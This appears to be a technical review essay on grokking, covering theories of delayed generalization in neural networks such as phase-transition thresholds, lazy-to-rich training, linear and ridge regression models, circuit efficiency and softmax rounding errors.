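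In another run at δ = 17.5, the late fall came at around step 80. Multiplying each of the three delays by the distance from the threshold, δ − 6, gives 1,200, 900 and 920. The delay is roughly inversely proportional to this distance, although three approximate readings can't establish a law.

The evidence for the threshold's position comes from a larger set of runs, with 60 random seeds at each of four dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000. A run counted as successful if the cosine between θ and θ\* reached 0.5. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around δ = 6 for GeLU and around 3.6 for the other activation, as predicted. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and some stopped earlier if the overlap had barely changed for 500 steps, so a neuron just above the threshold could count as a failure because it was slow. The learning rate also affects the threshold. It was 1.5 in the GeLU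 success-rate runs but 0.5 in the four runs in the table, so 6.0 is only an approximate threshold for the runs in the table.

These runs differ from the grokking that Power and colleagues discovered, because the neuron never fits its training data. At δ = 17.5, training and test loss both end near 0.6, since one GeLU neuron can't reproduce a square and 5,000 weights can't memorize 87,500 examples. The delays are also shorter, at most a few hundred steps. Montanari and Wang use "grokking" to mean that the gap between training and test loss first grows and then closes.

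The early phase also need not be lazy in this theory. In the theory's limit, the weights can move a distance comparable to their initial length in the first few steps while their overlap with θ\* remains zero. This would count as rich training by relative weight movement, yet none of the movement helps on new data. This result agrees with the evidence from other networks that features change on the plateau before generalization begins.

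Networks can also learn the feature before they overfit. According to Montanari and Wang, *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses wide networks whose single hidden direction is easy in the sense above. Those networks learn the feature within a time of order 1 and overfit only on a slower timescale, so separate timescales don't imply grokking. Generalization comes late when the early gradients don't reveal the hidden direction, a condition that resembles the poor kernel-task alignment in Kumar and colleagues' account.

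There is less evidence for wider networks. The theorems apply either to one neuron or to a large number of neurons, with d taken to infinity first. In simulations with five GeLU neurons, success rose at around δ = 3.5. When Montanari and Wang increased the width and the dimension together, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200, the transition moved slightly toward larger δ, so its position had not yet settled at these sizes.

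### Does the change sharpen with size?

If the success rate jumps at δ_c in the limit of infinite size, then near δ_c it should depend on δ and d only through a combination such as

(δ − δ_c)d^(1/ν),

for some positive exponent ν. The curves then become steeper as d grows, and they fall onto a single curve when plotted against this combination, which physicists call a data collapse.

Rubin and colleagues do report sharpening, though d varied only fourfold across their four sizes. The phase-retrieval curves of Montanari and Wang also cover a fourfold range, and they test the predicted position of the change, not how its steepness depends on d. If 1/ν were ½, a fourfold increase in d would only double the steepness. With 60 runs per point, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a wider range of sizes would improve the test. The strongest argument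 for a true transition in this model is therefore the theorem about the Hessian, which is exact in the limit.

Two other preprints from 2026 look for signs of a transition in networks that learn modular arithmetic. Like Montanari and Wang's, they name no journal or conference.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) varied weight decay (λ) rather than data. Transformers trained on half of the table for addition modulo 97 rarely generalized when λ was below about 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.020, from 210 runs). Generalization became more common above that value, and nearly all the networks generalized by λ = 0.1. The time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as λ rose from 0.1 to 2. Training collapsed at λ = 10.

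A fixed training length can produce this kind of threshold without a phase transition. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, training ends before networks with weak decay generalize, and training for twice as long would halve the apparent threshold. Verma used three model sizes, from 0.82 million to 85 million parameters, and found overlapping confidence intervals for the threshold in the two smaller models. A stable threshold is compatible with a transition but doesn't show that the change becomes sharper as models grow. Verma leaves identifying the type of transition to later work with a denser data collapse. The same preprint reports that Bi and colleagues (2026) looked for crossings of the Binder cumulant, a ratio of moments whose curves for different sizes meet near a transition. This is a more suitable test, although crossings over a narrow range of sizes would still need support from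 a good data collapse.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, use renormalization, which repeatedly replaces neighbouring parts of a system with a single larger part and tracks how the strength of the interactions between parts changes. Near a phase transition, the rates of change determine the exponents that describe the transition.

Chen and colleagues trained 30 networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97 and used the second derivatives of the loss to measure how strongly each pair of neurons interacts. Because neurons in a layer have no positions, they arranged the neurons in a line with strongly interacting ones close together, then merged adjacent pairs into 250 blocks. They used a linear fit to relate two average interaction strengths before merging to the same two afterwards. The exponents from this fit agreed within 1–10%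 with exponents from direct measurements, which used the training epoch in place of temperature.

The agreement is weak evidence for a transition, because this benchmark contains only one network size. Merging neurons within a trained network doesn't show how a larger trained network would behave. When the neurons are arranged in a line, their interactions are only weakly local. The nearest pairs interact just 2.1 times as strongly as the farthest, and placing strongly interacting neurons together tends to produce some decline with distance. One of the fitted map's two eigenvalues is −1.62, whereas the standard theory writes each eigenvalue as a positive power of the block size.

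The critical point is uncertain too. The squared weight norm varied most between runs at epoch 118, but test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, and Chen and colleagues chose the later epoch as the critical point. They call their thermodynamic terms effective descriptions, partly because independent training runs are not an equilibrium ensemble. They studied a change over training time with a fixed amount of data, so their results provide little evidence about whether feature learning has a threshold in n/d.

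### How a sharp threshold permits a smooth change

A threshold in δ and a gradual change in time can both occur in the same network. Suppose that above the threshold the overlap o with the hidden direction follows the simple growth law

do/dt = g·o(1 − o²),

which is only an illustration. The rate g is positive above the threshold and falls to zero there. Starting from o = 1/√d, the overlap reaches 0.1 and then 0.9 after the following times:

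| d | Time to reach 0.1 | Further time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.0/g | 3.0/g |
| 10^6 | 4.6/g | 3.0/g |
| 10^10 | 9.2/g | 3.0/g |

As d grows, the plateau lengthens with log d and the threshold in δ gets sharper, but the rise keeps the same smooth shape and gets no faster. At d = 5,000 the plateau is shorter than the rise, which is consistent with Montanari and Wang's remark that the two phases are only modestly separated at moderate d.

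The amount of data determines whether g is positive, and the size of g determines how long generalization takes. Close to the threshold, a very slow run looks the same as one that will never generalize. Power and colleagues found that slightly less data made generalization happen much later. This could mean that the amount of data was approaching a threshold, or only that the delay grows very quickly as data is removed. They did not repeat the measurement across larger and larger tables, so their result cannot distinguish between the two.

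In Kumar and colleagues' model, a larger output scale α makes training lazier and slows feature learning, so the early fit removes more of the training errors before the features change. Because those errors enter the Hessian through ℓ′, a large α might also raise the data threshold.

Montanari and Wang examine the opposite extreme, in which the initial weights are close to zero and the activation is quadratic near zero. The gradient is negligible at first, and the neuron follows the Hessian from the start, without an early period of overfitting. They do not vary σ or α between these extremes, so it remains open how the threshold depends on laziness.

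## Delayed generalization without a lazy-to-rich change

Training never changes the features φ of a linear model f(x) = w·φ(x), so the model's NTK, φ(x)·φ(x′), stays constant and the model cannot move from lazy to rich training. Linear models can still generalize long after they fit their training data, so late generalization alone does not show that a network learned its features late.

### Directions in which the data vary little

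Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student to reproduce the outputs of a linear teacher. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers with variance one, and the labels contain no noise. If D is the difference between the student's weights and the teacher's, gradient flow with learning rate η gives

dD/dt = −2ηCD, with C = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The training loss is DᵀCD and the test loss is ‖D‖². Along an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue μ, the squared error in the weights shrinks as e^(−4ημt). This error is multiplied by μ in the training loss but enters the test loss in full. If the training inputs vary little in some direction, the student learns that direction slowly, and the remaining error adds little to the training loss. It adds more to the test loss because new inputs vary as much in that direction as in any other.

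When d and n are large and d is below n, the smallest eigenvalue is close to g², where g = 1 − √(d/n). Late in training, both losses shrink as e^(−4ηg²t), and the test loss is larger by a factor of 1/g². It therefore needs an extra time of about

log(1/g)/(2ηg²)

to reach the same low level. The delay vanishes when examples are plentiful and grows without bound as d approaches n.

Much of this delay comes from measuring accuracy rather than loss. Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below 0.001. For d/n = 0.9 and η = 0.01, training accuracy reaches 95% around step 2,400 and test accuracy around step 23,000, according to their late-time formulas. By step 2,400, the test loss has already fallen by about 98%, but only about 17% of test predictions count as correct. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artifact of how they define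 accuracy. Larger initial weights have the same effect as a stricter error threshold, so they lengthen the delay in accuracy without changing how lazy the model is.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) reports similar delays in classification when a linear boundary only just fails to separate the training examples. If one can separate them, the model ends up overfitting instead of generalizing late. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) finds that adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs can widen the gap between training and test accuracy.

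If d exceeds n, some directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The training data provide no information about these directions, and without weight decay the test loss stops falling at 1 − n/d of its initial value, which is one third for d/n = 1.5.

### Ridge regression

Weight decay acts on these unconstrained directions too, but slowly, as in Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir's linear example. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the model fits early, predicts badly for a long time and eventually generalizes. They study ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has m fixed features, more than the number of examples n, and the labels come from a linear rule w\*·φ(x). One step of gradient descent is

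w ← w − (η/n) Σᵢ [(w − w\*)·φ(xᵢ)] φ(xᵢ) − ηλw.

Every term in the sum is a multiple of some φ(xᵢ), so the data can move w only within the space that the training features span. Let a be the component of w along one of the eigenvectors in that space, where μ is now an eigenvalue of the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. Let w⊥ be the part of w perpendicular to the whole space. They change separately:

a ← a − ημ(a − a\*) − ηλa

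w⊥ ← (1 − ηλ)w⊥.

When λ is much smaller than μ, the component a approaches its correct value a\* at a rate close to ημ, and the training error disappears quickly. The perpendicular part does not affect the training outputs, but it adds a random function to the predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes it, at the much slower rate ηλ.

The theorem turns these rates into bounds. The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², and b is an upper limit on the length of φ(x). Let t₁ be the last step at which the training error is at least ε, and t₂ the first step at which the test error is at most c, where c is no smaller than ε. With high probability,

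t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖w₀‖²/ε) / (2ημ_train)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)σ² / (2(√(c/μ_pop) + ‖w\*‖)²)] / (4ηλ).

Here μ_train is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the training set, and μ_pop is the smallest eigenvalue of the same average over all inputs. The test error also ends up below ε for good. The theorem requires the following, up to constants and a factor for the allowed probability of failure:

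| Quantity | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, n | At least b⁴‖w\*‖⁴/ε² | The final solution generalizes |
| Surplus features, m − n | At least ‖w\*‖²/σ² and c/(μ_pop σ²) | The perpendicular part is large enough to spoil predictions |
| Weight decay, λ | At most ε/‖w\*‖² and b√ε/‖w\*‖ | Weight decay does not spoil the fit |
| Learning rate, η | Below 1/(λ + b²) | The steps are stable |

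The upper bound on t₁ does not depend on λ, while the lower bound on t₂ grows as 1/λ, so a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. For the settings in Xu and colleagues' experiments (n = 100, m = 1,000, σ = 1, η = 1, λ = 10⁻⁴ and an error level of 0.01), a version of the bounds for Gaussian features gives at most about 1,500 steps to fit the training data and at least about 12,000 to generalize.

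This experiment is a weak test of learning, though. With a true weight vector of length one and features of variance 1/1,000, the average squared label is 0.001. A model that always output zero would already meet the error target of 0.01, and the late improvement comes mainly from the decay of the initial random function. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a rectified-linear network and found that the delay depended on the settings in qualitatively the same way, but the function to be learned was zero everywhere, which requires no features. The theorem also covers tasks where always outputting zero would do poorly.

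In the proof, the test error from the perpendicular part is proportional to σ²(1 − ηλ)^(2t), so undoing the effect of a large σ takes about (log σ)/(ηλ) steps. Lyu and colleagues derived the same dependence on σ and λ for networks that leave the kernel solution. A delay that fits this formula is therefore no evidence that features changed.

Starting from a zero output separates the two mechanisms. If a linear model starts with w = 0, its perpendicular part stays at zero and this delay disappears. Lyu and colleagues' network for modular addition also started with a zero output, but it still generalized late, and raising σ delayed it further. Its delay therefore needs another explanation, and a change of features remains a good candidate.

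According to Xu and colleagues, nobody has yet proved all three stages for a network that moves from lazy to rich training. They attempted a proof for a two-layer network with a target of zero. NTK theory shows that each neuron stays close to its initial weights, but many small movements can still add up to a correct output, so the theory doesn't guarantee that bad predictions persist.

### Kernel machines that update their features

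Kernel regression normally keeps its features fixed. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, used an algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine, which alternates between fitting a kernel and changing it. In one version, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)²,

and the matrix M starts as the identity. Each round fits the training labels exactly and then computes

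G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓf(xᵢ)∇ₓf(xᵢ)ᵀ,

added up over the outputs. These gradients are with respect to the input, not the weights, so G records which input directions affect the prediction most. The next round uses the square root of G as M, which gives those directions more influence on the similarity between inputs.

Mallinar and colleagues applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. The training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss barely changed, even when they measured it only on the output for the correct answer. Accuracy then jumped to 100%. Unlike in Levi and colleagues' linear model, the continuous test loss did not show progress before accuracy rose.

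The matrix M did reveal it. By the end, its blocks for addition and subtraction were close to circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. M's distance from this pattern and its similarity to the final matrix both improved gradually from the early rounds. To test whether the pattern matters, Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices. Ordinary kernel machines, which can't update their features, then learned the tasks easily, and neural networks needed far less training time.

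These experiments support the claim that a model that fits its training data exactly but does not generalize can later generalize because its features improve. The first round even produces a kernel solution whose features are not adapted to the task. But the experiments do not support the role of the initialization scale σ, because the algorithm has no network weights for gradient descent to train. With the quadratic kernel, multiplying the initial M by a constant has no effect on later rounds, because the coefficients of the fit compensate.

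The features also improve from the start, as they do in many networks before grokking, so there is no lazy period. The algorithm is designed to change M after every exact fit, so it cannot explain what moves gradient descent away from a kernel solution or how many steps that takes.

### A weak useful feature among strong useless ones

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* traces the delay to a useful feature with a small amplitude. The label y is +1 or −1. One input coordinate, the core feature, equals sy for a small number s, so it determines the label completely. The other d coordinates, z, are nuisance features, which are Gaussian noise unrelated to the label. The model is

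f = uv(sy) + w·z,

with trainable weights u, v and w. It generalizes well when the core coefficient θ = suv is large compared with ‖w‖.

The nuisance weights learn quickly, because their inputs are large, and fit chance correlations between noise and labels. If d is only slightly below n, this is enough for high training accuracy. The core coefficient lags behind because its input is small. If u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, it soon follows

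dθ/dt ≈ 2s(1 − d/n)θ(1 − θ),

and the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ as the core feature takes over. For n = 400, d = 360 and s = 0.01, test accuracy reaches 95% when θ is about 0.83. According to the asymptotic formula, that takes about 3,100 units of time if θ starts at 0.01, and 5,400 if it starts at 0.0001.

The evidence is theorems about this model and simulations that agree with them. With s = 0.01 and λ = 0, the time to generalize grew as predicted, linearly with log(1/θ₀), where θ₀ is the initial core coefficient. When d approaches n, the model also generalizes later than it learns the core feature, because the remaining nuisance weights still disturb its predictions.

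Two predictions differ from those of the lazy-to-rich account. Smaller initial weights on the core feature lengthen the delay, whereas larger initial weights lengthen it in the lazy-to-rich account. Stronger weight decay also lengthens the delay instead of shortening it, because a weak feature needs large weights u and v, which the penalty suppresses. In the setting above with λ = 0.001, the core coefficient tends to zero and test accuracy never reaches 95%.

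The paper compares its fast and slow phases to the lazy-to-rich transition but does not identify them with a change in the NTK. The NTK of this model is

K(x, x′) = 2sθyy′ + z·z′.

If θ rises from 0.01 to 1, the core term grows a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.02. But z·z is about 360 for a typical input, so the kernel as a whole hardly changes. The model learns to use its core feature late, but this doesn't require large initial weights, and an overall measure of kernel change would barely show it.

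### Circuits of different efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, attribute the delay to competition between two circuits, which are parts of the network that each compute an answer. One memorizes the training examples and develops early, while the other generalizes but develops slowly. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning it reaches the same loss with a smaller weight norm, so weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

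Efficiency depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, whereas a general rule does not. Below some critical training-set size, memorizing is therefore more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on datasets near this size and found two effects that support the explanation. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalized loses its test accuracy when it continues training on too little data. In "semi-grokking", test accuracy rises late but only part of the way.

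Kumar and colleagues accept much of this description and match the memorizing circuit to lazy training and the generalizing one to rich training. They reject the role of efficiency because the weight norm rose in their own grokking runs. These counterexamples show that efficiency can't explain every case, but they used squared loss and no weight decay. Varma and colleagues proposed the theory for cross-entropy training with weight decay, so the counterexamples do little to weaken it there.

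Ungrokking distinguishes the efficiency explanation from Kumar and colleagues' version of the lazy-to-rich account, which does not explain why a network with good features would return to memorization. It does not distinguish the efficiency explanation from Lyu and colleagues' version, in which weight decay also favours the solution with the smallest norm. These two explanations differ on the early phase, where Lyu and colleagues' theorem requires the solution to use the initial features, but the efficiency explanation allows a memorizing circuit to have already learned features of its own.

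### Rounding errors in the softmax

The computer's limited precision can also keep a network from generalizing. According to Xu and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2025) showed that rounding errors, which they call softmax collapse, prevent grokking when a network is trained without regularization.

The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the running total leaves the total unchanged. Once the correct score exceeds every other score by about 17, the computed probability of the correct label is therefore exactly 1. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct score are then both zero. Weight decay can prevent this by keeping the scores small.

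With cross-entropy and no weight decay, scores grow roughly as log t. In the single-weight example, r = log(1 + t) reaches 17 when t is about 24 million. Lyu and colleagues' network began to generalize without weight decay only around t = 10^100. Training with an ordinary 32-bit softmax would have stalled long before that.

The lazy-to-rich account describes exact gradients, so numerical precision plays no role in it. If rounding is the obstacle, switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which raises the limit from about 17 to about 37, should let some networks generalize that would otherwise stop learning, even with the same initial weights and output scale. Rounding would then explain why some networks never generalize, but not how long they would take with exact arithmetic. It isn't a general cause of delay, because Kumar and colleagues' runs with squared loss have no softmax, and *Grokking at the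 Edge of Linear Separability* also finds grokking without numerical errors.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Kumar and colleagues call the change from lazy to rich training "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed feature learning, so they allow that delays can have other causes. Their claim does not cover linear models, which learn no features.

The change from lazy training to feature learning produces grokking only if the initial features suit the task poorly and the available data let the network find better ones. In Lyu and colleagues' misgrokking task, the change instead ruined good predictions.

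If defenders of the account accept that delayed generalization can have other causes, a single case such as ridge regression no longer refutes it. But they then can't infer from a delay, or from its dependence on σ and λ, that a network began lazy. The account can still be tested on individual networks. If a network groks by this mechanism, its early predictions on new inputs, as well as its training loss, should match those of kernel regression with the initial NTK.

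If a change from lazy training to feature learning explains a model's late improvement, the model's linear approximation, trained separately with the same weight decay, should not show that improvement. Ridge regression is its own linear approximation, so the approximation improves just as late, which rules out this explanation there. In the core-and-nuisance model, with the settings above and θ starting at 0.01, the linear approximation would need about 90,000 units of time to reach 95% test accuracy, while the model itself needs 3,100. The late improvement in that model therefore depends on a changing kernel, even though the total change is tiny.

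Under this account, there should also be no long delay when the initial features already suit the task and the initial output is zero. Raising σ should then make training lazier without delaying generalization, because the kernel solution is already good. Kumar and colleagues saw training and test loss fall together when the labels followed the leading eigenvector of the initial kernel. They did not sweep σ with these labels, which would test the prediction directly.
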